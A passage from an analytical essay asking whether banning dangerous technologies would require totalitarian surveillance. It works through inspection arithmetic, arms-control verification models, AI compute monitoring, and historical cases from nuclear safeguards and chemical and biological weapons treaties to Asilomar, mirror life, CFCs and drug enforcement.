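More held that relinquishment would bring authoritarian control and would also fail. Postrel and Kurzweil made both kinds of argument too. The two claims seem at first to conflict. Saying that only tyranny could make a ban work implies that tyranny could do so, but if nothing could, it seems pointless to say what success would require.

On a scale from no surveillance to total surveillance, *w* is the lowest level at which the ban works and *t* is the lowest level at which the government becomes totalitarian. Joy believed that *w* was below *t*, so a country could enforce the ban and stay free. The surveillance charge is that *w* is at or above *t*. The futility objection is that the ban fails at every level, so there is no *w* to compare with *t*.

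More's sentence avoids this difficulty because it is about what would happen if governments tried. They would keep increasing surveillance without ever succeeding, and would pass *t* on the way. This is consistent, but it requires governments to respond to each failure by asking for more power, and they do not always do so. The United States banned alcohol in 1920, failed to stop people drinking, and gave up in 1933. A government that believed extinction was at stake would be slower to give up, which makes More's prediction more plausible for Joy's technologies than for alcohol. But that is a guess about politics, and More does not argue for it in his sentence.

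Critics can also combine the two claims as a dilemma, in which the ban fails below *t* and nobody should want it at *t* or above. They then need not decide whether total surveillance would succeed, since it is unacceptable either way. Postrel is probably best read this way. She thought that ordinary policing could not find one fugitive and that adequate policing would have to reach every bathroom. She therefore has to show both that moderate enforcement fails and that stricter enforcement is intolerable, but her examples support only the first claim.

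Kurzweil's 2005 argument was that relinquishment would be futile, and totalitarianism was one step in it. He thought that even a worldwide totalitarian system would probably fail to avert the danger, because work would continue underground and the people who might have built defences would lack the tools. He also thought that such a system was unlikely to arise, because the internet and mobile phones spread power and information too widely. As evidence, he cited the fax machines, photocopiers and personal computers that had helped to defeat the 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev. If he was right, the only kind of government that could attempt relinquishment is unlikely to exist, so the ban probably won't happen and nobody needs to fear that it will lead to tyranny.

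Critics have good reason to raise the futility objection as well, because it makes tyranny much easier to weigh against the danger. More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God is the best bet because it requires little sacrifice and might win eternal life. He agreed that relinquishment would be the rational and moral choice if it could greatly reduce the odds of extinction with little sacrifice. But he put its chance of success at practically zero, and thought a partial ban would make disaster more likely by disarming responsible people. He also counted against relinquishment the deaths from diseases that the new technologies might have cured. On those assumptions even a mild loss of liberty is unjustified, so he never had to ask how bad tyranny would be.

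A critic would have to ask whether the ban could work. Suppose strict enforcement would cut the chance of extinction this century from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. The critic would then have to argue that this reduction does not justify a police state, and say how harsh that state would be, how long it would last and whether anyone could later overthrow it.

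## What decides how much watching a ban needs

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships by treaty without sending inspectors, because they could learn from spies and newspapers what was in each other's shipyards. Nobody could check a ban on growing a particular bacterium that way. The first three premises of the surveillance objection are that a ban must stop nearly everyone, that small groups can do the banned work with common equipment, and that enforcement must therefore reach into private places. These premises apply much better to a ban on the bacterium than to a limit on battleships.

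Whether they are true of a given ban depends on how many places could do the work, whether the work has a chokepoint, how easily outsiders can tell it from permitted work, and how many violations can occur before the ban fails.

### Leakproof and delaying bans

Governments have seldom expected an arms treaty to expose every violation. Paul Nitze, who negotiated missile limits for the United States in the 1980s, called verification effective if it would reveal any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively", according to New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*. By this standard, verification can be effective even if it misses three extra tanks that a country has hidden in violation of a treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes the same standard and adds that a treaty's provisions can also deter cheating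 by making it more complicated and expensive.

A *delaying* ban succeeds if it makes the banned work slower, rarer or more expensive, even if some people cheat. A *leakproof* ban fails if a single violator succeeds. Joy's fear of self-replication implies a leakproof ban, but a delaying ban would be enough for Kurzweil's hope of gaining time to build defences.

A ban on nuclear weapons would have to be nearly leakproof, since a few hidden bombs would give their owner great power over a disarmed world. The Stimson Center (1997), a research institute in Washington, concluded that no verification regime could confirm that every state had complied, because a few devices are so hard to find. It thought verification could still reduce the uncertainty enough for governments to accept the remaining risk. Bombs need rare material and large plants, so certainty must be even harder to achieve for a technology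 that needs neither. This is a fair objection to anyone who promises a perfect ban, but defensive technology offers no certainty either, so the two policies have to be compared by the risks that remain under each.

A ban can survive violations that inspectors discover early. A forbidden experiment becomes a catastrophe only when someone finishes it and the product gets out. A project that takes five years gives inspectors many more chances to find it than one that takes a month.

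### Two hundred sites or a million

Suppose inspectors want a 90 per cent chance of catching a given violator within two years. Each year they choose sites at random, and they never miss a violation at a site they visit. If they visit a fraction *f* of the sites each year, the violator escapes in both years with probability (1 − *f*)². *f* must be about 68 per cent to reduce that probability to 10 per cent. The inspectors therefore need 137 visits a year if there are 200 sites, and about 684,000 if there are a million.

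A 90 per cent target is demanding. The safeguards glossary of the IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency, lists 90, 50 and 20 per cent as its common high, medium and low levels for sampling nuclear material. The same levels, with a stricter one added, give these numbers of visits:

| Chance of catching a given violator within two years | Visits a year, 200 sites | Visits a year, 1,000,000 sites |
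|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22 | 106,000 |
| 50% | 59 | 293,000 |
| 90% | 137 | 684,000 |
| 99% | 180 | 900,000 |

A delaying ban might work with a 50 per cent chance of catching each violator, especially if the prospect of prison discourages most people from trying. A leakproof ban requires catching every violator. If there are ten violators among the million sites and each has a 90 per cent chance of being caught, the chance of catching all ten is only about 35 per cent. Raising that chance to 90 per cent takes about 898,000 visits a year.

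The number of inspections also depends on how long the banned work takes and how easily inspectors can recognise it. If the work takes two years, inspectors must visit 137 of the 200 sites annually to have a 90 per cent chance of catching it before it is finished. They must visit 180 if it takes one year, but only 74 if it takes five. If they recognise only 80 per cent of the violations in front of them, the two-year case requires 171 visits a year. If they recognise fewer than about 68 per cent, even visiting every site annually is not enough in that case.

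However, the number of visits is a poor measure of lost freedom. Making 684,000 visits a year to a million licensed laboratories would be hugely expensive but still ordinary inspection, while making the same number of visits to a million homes would be what Postrel feared.

Random visits also require a list of places to visit, and a violator will try to stay off it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) points out that a verification regime's chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest part, because a rational cheater looks for the easiest way round. If inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of catching cheats at declared sites but only a 10 per cent chance of finding hidden sites, a cheat who can hide has about a 10 per cent chance of being caught.

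### What a chokepoint changes

A chokepoint lets inspectors watch a few sites instead of many. If a million workshops could do the banned work but all of them need an enzyme that 40 firms sell, inspectors can begin with those firms. They then have to deal with stocks that people bought before the ban, and with buyers who have a good reason to want the enzyme.

Whether a ban has a chokepoint can depend on which activity it prohibits. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) compares a ban on producing fissile material with a ban on making it into weapons. Production is slow and takes place in a few large plants. Weapon-making is quick and small in scale, and could be done at many military bases under the guise of testing ordinary explosives. Both bans have the same goal, but the second needs much more intrusive inspection.

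A single technology can also have a chokepoint at one scale and none at another. Proposals to watch advanced AI chips rely on large projects needing many of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that facilities with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, a powerful AI chip, can be detected, though that figure comes from a single analysis. But Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that developers produced about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models using less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size worldwide. A ban on giant training runs and a ban on research into better algorithms would therefore need very different amounts of watching.

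Expertise can also be a chokepoint. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI. That is a small group to monitor, but these researchers would matter less if AI systems did the research themselves.

### False alarms

Inspectors could visit fewer places by first screening them from a distance, for instance through purchase records. Suppose a screen flags 99 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent sites, which is about the false-alarm rate the IAEA generally accepts when checking for missing nuclear material.

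With two violators among 200 sites, this screen produces about two true alarms and two false ones, so inspectors find a violation at about half the sites it flags. With ten violators among a million sites, it produces about 10 true alarms and 10,000 false ones, so only about one flagged site in a thousand has a violation. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 100,000.

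Further screening could help, since a second test of the same quality would leave about 10 violators and 100 innocents, and a third would leave about 10 violators and one innocent. This works only if the tests' errors are unrelated. A laboratory with an innocent reason to buy suspicious equipment will often have an innocent reason to employ people with suspicious expertise, so it will fail both tests. Later tests are also likely to be more intrusive, because somebody has to open files or enter buildings.

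The ratio of false alarms to real violations gets worse as more people obey the ban. If fear of punishment reduces the number of violators from ten to one, the screen still flags about 10,000 innocent sites. Officials then spend nearly all their time investigating people who have done nothing wrong.

Tips avoid this problem because an informant starts with a particular place or person. Scher considers 28 measures, and whistleblowers and intelligence gathering seem to him the most promising for finding secret projects. He regards whistleblowing as minimally invasive but warns that officials could misuse some of the other measures for political repression. The argument that hidden work makes general surveillance necessary is therefore weak for large projects but much stronger for a person working alone.

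### What inspectors learn besides compliance

More inspection can also make a ban harder to agree on. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see enough to help an enemy. They use this to explain why states keep buying weapons when an agreement to stop would save both sides money. Fear of cheating alone doesn't explain it, they argue, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere.

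In their model, one state might arm in secret and another watches it. The first state can stay closed, leaving its rival to rely on spies and satellites, or open itself to inspection. An agreement has to meet two requirements. The *transparency requirement* is that detection is likely enough to make cheating unattractive. The *security requirement* is that inspection does not give the watching state so much useful information that it would rather attack or arm than keep the agreement. If no level of openness meets both, there will be no agreement.

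Leaving out the lower value of future gains, cheating does not pay when

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watcher detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the benefit of the agreement, which the cheat can lose. *G* is what the cheat gains by successfully arming rather than being punished, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected penalty, and the right side is the expected profit.

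Take *S* = 20, *G* = 60 and *k* = 1, in arbitrary units. If a secret effort has a 10 per cent chance of success per period, the watcher needs about a 17 per cent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success doubles to 20 per cent, the watcher needs about 44 per cent. Reducing the prize from 60 to 40 then lowers the required chance of detection to about 19 per cent. Coe and Vaynman therefore think that limiting a capable state to 100 nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than limiting it to none, because a few hidden bombs matter far more in a world with no others.

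The model is about governments, but the same inequality explains why Joy's lone fanatic is so hard to deter. Someone who values nothing the authorities can take away has an *S* of zero, so the expected penalty is zero however good the monitoring is. The authorities have to physically stop such a person, but imperfect monitoring can still deter everyone else.

Coe and Vaynman's most vivid evidence comes from Iraq. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at presidential palaces and the Special Security Office. The palaces were big enough to conceal weapons work, and the office had hidden the weapons programmes. But Saddam also lived in the palaces, and the office guarded him. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Full inspection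 might have proved that Iraq had suspended its programmes, but it might also have led to Saddam's death. American officials mostly took his resistance as a sign of guilt.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off Iraq would have accepted inspection and there would have been no war in 2003. That conclusion attributes a lot to one cause, and their account of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is easier to check because the terms changed during the negotiations. The United States first proposed inspections of missile facilities at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspections on the same terms. Its negotiators later proposed access to one production plant, with a sensor that could detect banned missiles leaving it without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership had also come to believe that inspection would embarrass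 its military more than endanger it, and the two sides reached an agreement.

None of this shows that strict verification leads to tyranny. In the model, "security" means the state's security, and in Iraq a dictatorship had the most to fear from inspectors. Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to need less outside inspection because so much about them is already public. When a ban needs too much inspection, they usually predict that governments will refuse to sign it. However, they treat the cost of monitoring as negligible, which is reasonable for a few dozen plants but not for a million homes, and they leave out the privacy of the people inside.

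### How technology limits the options

In a later paper, *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe ask which technologies make this trade-off severe. They note that almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, so dual use alone cannot explain why some agreements fail. They look at two properties.

*Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It is high when the two versions look different, follow different routes of development, appear in different places and take a long time to convert. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It tends to be high when a technology is cheap and has many uses. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and they will see more secrets unrelated to the agreement when integration is high.

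| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects, as with long-range rockets after 1970 | Agreements that rely on spying or restrict inspectors, as with warships |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Intrusive inspection of a narrow range of activities, as with nuclear technology | The "dead zone", where agreements mostly fail, as with cyber weapons |

Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 technologies, which they divided into 29 episodes because some technologies changed over time. They judged that 23 episodes strongly supported their theory, one supported it moderately and five were neutral. Because they did both the classifying and the judging, this tally is less persuasive than the cases in which a technology moved from one category to another.

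Missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. The Americans wanted to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and left from well-known launch centres. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Coe and Vaynman had credited better satellites. Both changes probably helped, so it is hard to say how much being able to tell the rockets apart contributed by itself.

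Limits on space weapons became harder to verify as satellite technology developed. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections. American intelligence thought at the time that it could recognise such weapons. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armies and businesses depended on satellites. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might reveal too much about other American space systems.

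Only five of the episodes fall in the dead zone, and politics may explain some of the failures. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that verification matters only once rivals are willing to make a deal. Biological weapons are the only dead-zone case with an agreement, the 1972 convention, which has no inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe also put military AI in the dead zone and expect attempts to control it to fail. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) replies that states can control the development of superintelligence even if the trade-off is not ideal.

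For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do instead of what they possess. Other governments could then watch for harmful acts without monitoring laboratories. Because they could respond only after the damage was done, this approach suits a ban meant to delay a technology but is useless for one that must be leakproof.

### Broader bans can need less watching

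The two models also make it harder to choose between broad and fine-grained relinquishment. In a footnote, Coe and Vaynman imagine that the interwar powers had banned all motor vehicles, civilian as well as military. Inspectors would not have had to work out whether a factory was making tractors or preparing to make tanks. Spies alone might have been enough to enforce the ban, but the powers would have had to give up every car and lorry.

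Narrow limits of the kind Kurzweil preferred avoid that price, but they may increase the intrusion on each laboratory.

The surveillance charge is weakest against a ban on work that needs scarce material and large, distinctive facilities. Such work is already too hard for small groups, so the charge's second premise fails. Where the work is easy but the ban only has to delay the technology, the first premise fails, and tips, sales records and occasional inspections may be enough. The charge is strongest when one success could be catastrophic, ordinary equipment is enough and the work looks harmless. Engineering a plague could come to meet these conditions as the necessary skills and equipment spread.

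## How past bans and limits on technology were enforced

Governments and scientists have banned or restricted several dangerous technologies since 1945. Most of these efforts needed no more than a few hundred inspectors, and one major treaty has none. Whether these cases answer the surveillance objection depends on why so little monitoring was enough and what the inspectors missed.

### The 1946 plan to own the mines

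In January 1946 the US State Department asked five consultants to work out how countries could jointly control atomic energy. One was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. Like most people, they first considered inspection, but by March they had unanimously rejected it as the sole safeguard in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946).

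Some of the consultants' reasons anticipated the surveillance objection. Atomic power and atomic bombs require much of the same work, so inspectors at a nationally owned plant would have to judge its owners' intentions. The consultants cited an estimate that a single uranium-separation plant would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists and technologists worked, "probably including students". The consultants thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

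The Acheson-Lilienthal plan is the clearest historical case of a broader ban that needs less surveillance. Under the plan, an international authority would own the world's uranium and run the dangerous plants, while countries and private laboratories would remain free to do everything else. A chapter of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, explains the advantage. If any country may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors have to track the ore to find out how it is used. If only the authority may mine it, anyone else who opens a mine has broken the rules, whatever the ore is for.

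The plan relied on uranium being the only natural substance able to sustain a chain reaction. The consultants wrote that if atomic energy could come from clay or iron, protection would be "vastly more difficult". The technologies Joy wanted to relinquish are closer to that harder case, because they don't depend on a single rare material.

Oppenheimer did not want a world state, and according to the Global Governance Forum he thought the authority could work without immediate reform of the United Nations. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of the proposal to the UN in June 1946. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes his plan as based on the consultants' report, but Baruch added punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and the two countries went on to build tens of thousands of warheads. The plan therefore shows only that well-informed people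 saw an alternative to watching scientists. That alternative required governments to give up national control of a major industry, which they were unwilling to do.

### Nuclear safeguards

Inspection of national plants became the main method, though the consultants had thought it hopeless by itself. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the IAEA check their nuclear material. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers and install cameras to record whether anyone moves it.

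The IAEA's safeguards operation is small. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the agency's figures for 2025 as nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states, nearly 1,400 cameras and more than 24,000 seals. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots €171.4 million to nuclear verification in 2026, or about two cents for each person on Earth. In 2023, according to the IAEA, its 848 safeguards staff spent 14,302 days in the field and had 1,367 sites to cover, or about ten days a site. Borchers's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* puts the number of inspectors at 350, only slightly more than the consultants of 1946 expected one plant to need.

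The IAEA saves effort by concentrating on chokepoints. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how analysts list the ways each country could obtain material for a bomb and estimate how long each would take. They give the most attention to routes that would take two years or less, especially those involving plutonium or highly enriched uranium. They also study satellite images and trade records to look for hidden nuclear plants.

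People outside the nuclear industry lose almost no privacy, because the cameras monitor fuel stores and equipment, and enforcement doesn't require knowing what physicists do at home.

During the 1980s, Iraq ran a secret uranium enrichment programme while the IAEA visited its declared sites and found nothing wrong. The programme became known only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. According to Borchers, one of the clues was traces of uranium on the clothing of hostages whom Iraq had held at nuclear facilities.

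The response was the Additional Protocol of 1997. A country that accepts it must report on more of its nuclear activities, from uranium mines to research, and let inspectors visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples. This expands inspection considerably, but only within the nuclear industry and its suppliers. By June 2025, 144 states had the protocol in force and 47 others with safeguards agreements did not. Whether a state has the protocol in force affects what the agency can certify. For 2023, the agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 74 states, but for 107 others it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

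North Korea shows that detecting a violation may not be enough to stop it. In 1992 inspectors found that its account of its plutonium was inconsistent. It left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors later returned, but North Korea expelled them in 2009. Georgia Tech notes that outsiders now depend on satellite images, airborne particles and seismic data.

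Iran is the most serious current case. On 12 June 2025 it declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) planned to visit the next day. Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States later joined in. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The agency estimates that before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further (Kelly, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, 2026). Iran has not told the agency how much survived or where it is.

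A second war began in February 2026 and stopped all inspections in Iran. By June inspectors had returned to one site, the Bushehr power station, as the IAEA (2026) told its board. The two sides disagreed over whether an interim peace accord that month gave inspectors access. In November four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. Iran's envoy replied that critics were blaming the victim for a disruption that the attackers had caused, as Iranian state media reported in Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

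The dispute fits Coe and Vaynman's security requirement. A government that expects more air strikes has a reason to hide its uranium even if it does not intend to build a bomb. The attacks badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, but they ended the inspections that outsiders had used to locate the uranium. More surveillance of ordinary Iranians would not help the agency, because the Iranian government is the one refusing access.

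### Secrecy about nuclear research

Americans lost more freedom to nuclear secrecy than to inspection. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called "restricted data", which covered the design of atomic weapons, the production of the material for them and the use of that material to generate power. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen who has never seen a government document, until officials release it.

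In 1979 a federal judge barred *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, although the article's author said he had used public sources. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. Scientists with access to secrets had to let the government investigate their politics and friendships. The FBI tapped Oppenheimer's telephone, and in 1954 the government withdrew his security clearance.

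These losses came from protecting a weapons programme rather than from relinquishment itself, but they are good reason for caution about Joy's later proposals to restrict dangerous information. The secrecy also did little to delay the Soviet Union, since its spies had passed on much of the bomb's design before the law existed.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers a much larger and more ordinary industry. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which is based in The Hague and has about 500 staff and a budget of roughly €80 million a year. They watched governments destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, and the United States was the last to finish, in 2023.

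OPCW inspectors also visit commercial plants. Governments must list chemicals of particular concern and declare plants that made more than 200 tonnes of other organic chemicals in the previous year. The threshold is 30 tonnes for a chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, which are found in many chemical weapons. The OPCW cut its planned industrial inspections from 241 a year to 200 a year for 2024 and 2025. Thousands of plants are open to inspection, so most go years without a visit.

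The thresholds exempt small workshops, which are what critics of relinquishment worry about. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, made the nerve agent sarin in its own buildings and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, two years before the convention took effect. A 30-tonne threshold would not have exposed a smaller workshop, but neighbours had complained of strange smells, and months before the attack the police had found traces of sarin by-products near the cult's compound. The police moved slowly, partly because they were wary of investigating a religious organisation. Japan could probably have prevented the attack by acting on ordinary leads, without watching everyone.

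The convention lets any member that suspects another of cheating demand a *challenge inspection* at any site in that member's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one, so nobody knows how well the procedure would work. Governments may fear retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

The reach of the Chemical Weapons Convention worried American lawyers, so Congress required a warrant when an owner refuses to let inspectors in. Federal prosecutors later used the law that implements the treaty against Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who had spread irritant chemicals on the car, door and mailbox of her husband's lover. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not apply to such a local crime. The case shows that prosecutors may try to apply a law against chemical weapons to a domestic quarrel, and that an independent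 court can stop them.

Syria is the convention's worst failure. It joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But it kept some, and its air force dropped sarin on Khan Shaykhun in 2017. It also used chlorine, which no treaty can eliminate because towns need it to purify water. The OPCW repeatedly reported gaps in Syria's declaration but could not search the country freely until rebels overthrew the government in December 2024. Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026) records a speaker saying that Syria may have been required to declare at least two of the places the OPCW visited in 2025. By then, fighting in the region had halted further visits.

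### Biological weapons

Biological weapons are much closer to what Joy feared. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, only a support office in Geneva with about four staff. The convention did not reduce ordinary people's privacy, but it had no way to detect the largest known violation of any arms treaty.

Reynolds and Kopel used that violation to argue that bans backfire. The Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines, soon after signing the convention in 1972. It employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, smallpox and other diseases for use as weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and officials blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected a weapons programme but had little proof until a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris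 Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted to the programme in 1992.

The treaty probably did not cause the expansion. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas stress the influence of Soviet biologists, who persuaded the leadership that the new molecular biology would produce better weapons. The biologists would probably have made that case without a treaty.

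The programme also suggests that a police state would not necessarily make a ban effective. Soviet citizens lived under some of the closest surveillance in the world, but the state itself was breaking the ban, and its secret police helped to hide the laboratories. Mass surveillance would catch private offenders only if the authorities wanted to enforce the ban.

From 1995 to 2001 negotiators tried to add verification to the convention. Their draft protocol required countries to declare their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain other facilities. Inspectors would have made short visits to a random selection of these, with two weeks' notice, and could have investigated suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, saying that it would fail to catch cheats and would endanger biodefence and commercial secrets. Both complaints were plausible.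 A laboratory can hide or destroy a small culture in less than two weeks. The visits would have intruded on companies and government laboratories, but hardly at all on private citizens.

One explanation for why so few people have used biological weapons, despite almost no policing, is that they are much harder to make than they look. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley drew on interviews with former Soviet and American weapons scientists to argue that success depends on *tacit* knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by working together and cannot fully write down. Soviet plants struggled to reproduce one another's results even when they had the instructions. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin hurt nobody. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi had made a similar argument about nuclear weapons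 in 1995, suggesting that if designers stopped work for long enough, the skill might die out, partly "uninventing" the bomb.

A ban can work by letting skills lapse, which is encouraging for relinquishment. But this is a weak basis for a permanent ban, because commercial kits, contract laboratories and better software all reduce the skill a person needs. An attacker may also already have the skill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory who had both the skill and the material, posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, the most successful biological attack in recent American history. Some scientists dispute that conclusion, but if it is right, closer supervision of a few laboratories would have done more good than watching the public.

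### Restraint among scientists

Scientists have sometimes set limits themselves, as Joy hoped they would. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different species. No law required it, but as far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. The following February about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them.

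The US National Institutes of Health turned these rules into guidelines in 1976 and enforced them through its grants. Local committees reviewed proposals. Some people broke the rules. In 1977 a team in San Francisco used a piece of DNA that the institutes had not yet certified, and in 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California used altered genes to treat two patients abroad without his university's approval. Cline lost grants but did not go to prison. The guidelines became much looser as the feared accidents failed to happen.

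Asilomar worked because few laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on public money, and their scientists expected to resume work soon. Because it was a short delay followed by detailed limits, it provides little evidence about whether scientists would give up a field for good.

The ban on editing *heritable* human genes, which pass to a person's children, requires longer restraint. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. China's rule was a guideline without criminal penalties. He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, recruited couples anyway, and in 2018 twin girls were born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Several foreign scientists knew of his plans beforehand. Some advised him against them, but none raised a public alarm, which counts against Joy's reliance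 on whistleblowers. The journalist Antonio Regalado broke the story after finding the trial listed in a public register. In 2019 a court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

Enforcement came too late to protect the twins, but the damage did not spread, as damage from a self-copying organism might, and no wave of imitators followed.

The closest case to relinquishment in Joy's sense is the proposal not to create *mirror life*. The molecules of life, like gloves, can be left- or right-handed. Proteins use left-handed building blocks and DNA uses right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would reverse them all. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism, and that it might spread through people, animals and plants with few natural enemies. They proposed that nobody create one and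 that funders refuse to pay for attempts. One of them, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave the project up.

Further meetings followed in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium. Much of the debate has been about where research should stop. Mirror proteins may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but a mirror ribosome, which would make such proteins, would bring a whole mirror organism closer. The scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would take a lot of work. Joy's case for acting early is strongest at this stage, when enforcers need to follow only a few laboratories, funders and suppliers of mirror molecules.

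### The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Billions of people owned products containing CFCs, but fairly few companies made the chemicals. Governments could therefore control production and trade without inspecting homes. Companies found substitutes, a fund helped poorer countries switch, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Consumers paid somewhat more for some products and repairs.

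Smugglers brought CFCs into the United States during the 1990s, and scientists reported a larger breach in 2018. Stephen Montzka and colleagues wrote in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012. Measurements in South Korea and Japan later traced much of the increase to eastern China, where investigators had found foam makers using CFC-11. The Chinese authorities acted and emissions fell. The scientists could detect the violation by sampling air, without entering any building, because CFC-11 leaks out and lasts for decades, unlike a microbe in a sealed flask.

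### Drugs as the opposite case

Illegal drugs fit the second premise of the surveillance objection better than any weapon does. Small groups can grow or make them, buyers and sellers both want the trade to continue, and no victim is likely to report it. So police have to search cars and homes and listen in on conversations to find it.

Enforcement of drug prohibition in the United States has been highly intrusive. Judges authorised 3,576 wiretaps in 2013, according to the federal courts' annual report, and drugs were the most serious suspected offence in 87 per cent of the applications. The American Civil Liberties Union's *War Comes Home* (2014) examined more than 800 deployments of heavily armed police units and found that 62 per cent were for drug searches. In at least 36 per cent of those searches, officers found no contraband. Police made about 1.5 million drug arrests in 2019, mostly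 for possession. On a typical day, American prisons and jails hold roughly 350,000 people for drug offences.

Despite all this, drugs remain easy to find. The UN's *World Drug Report 2025* estimated that 316 million people worldwide used an illegal drug in 2023. Prohibition raises prices and probably reduces use, so it partly succeeds as a delaying ban, but it is far from preventing all use.

Even in the illegal drug trade, targeting major suppliers helped for a while. In 1995 American authorities shut down two suppliers that provided more than half of the chemicals used to make methamphetamine. Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia (2009) found that the drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity came close to its old level within 18 months, because producers found other sources.

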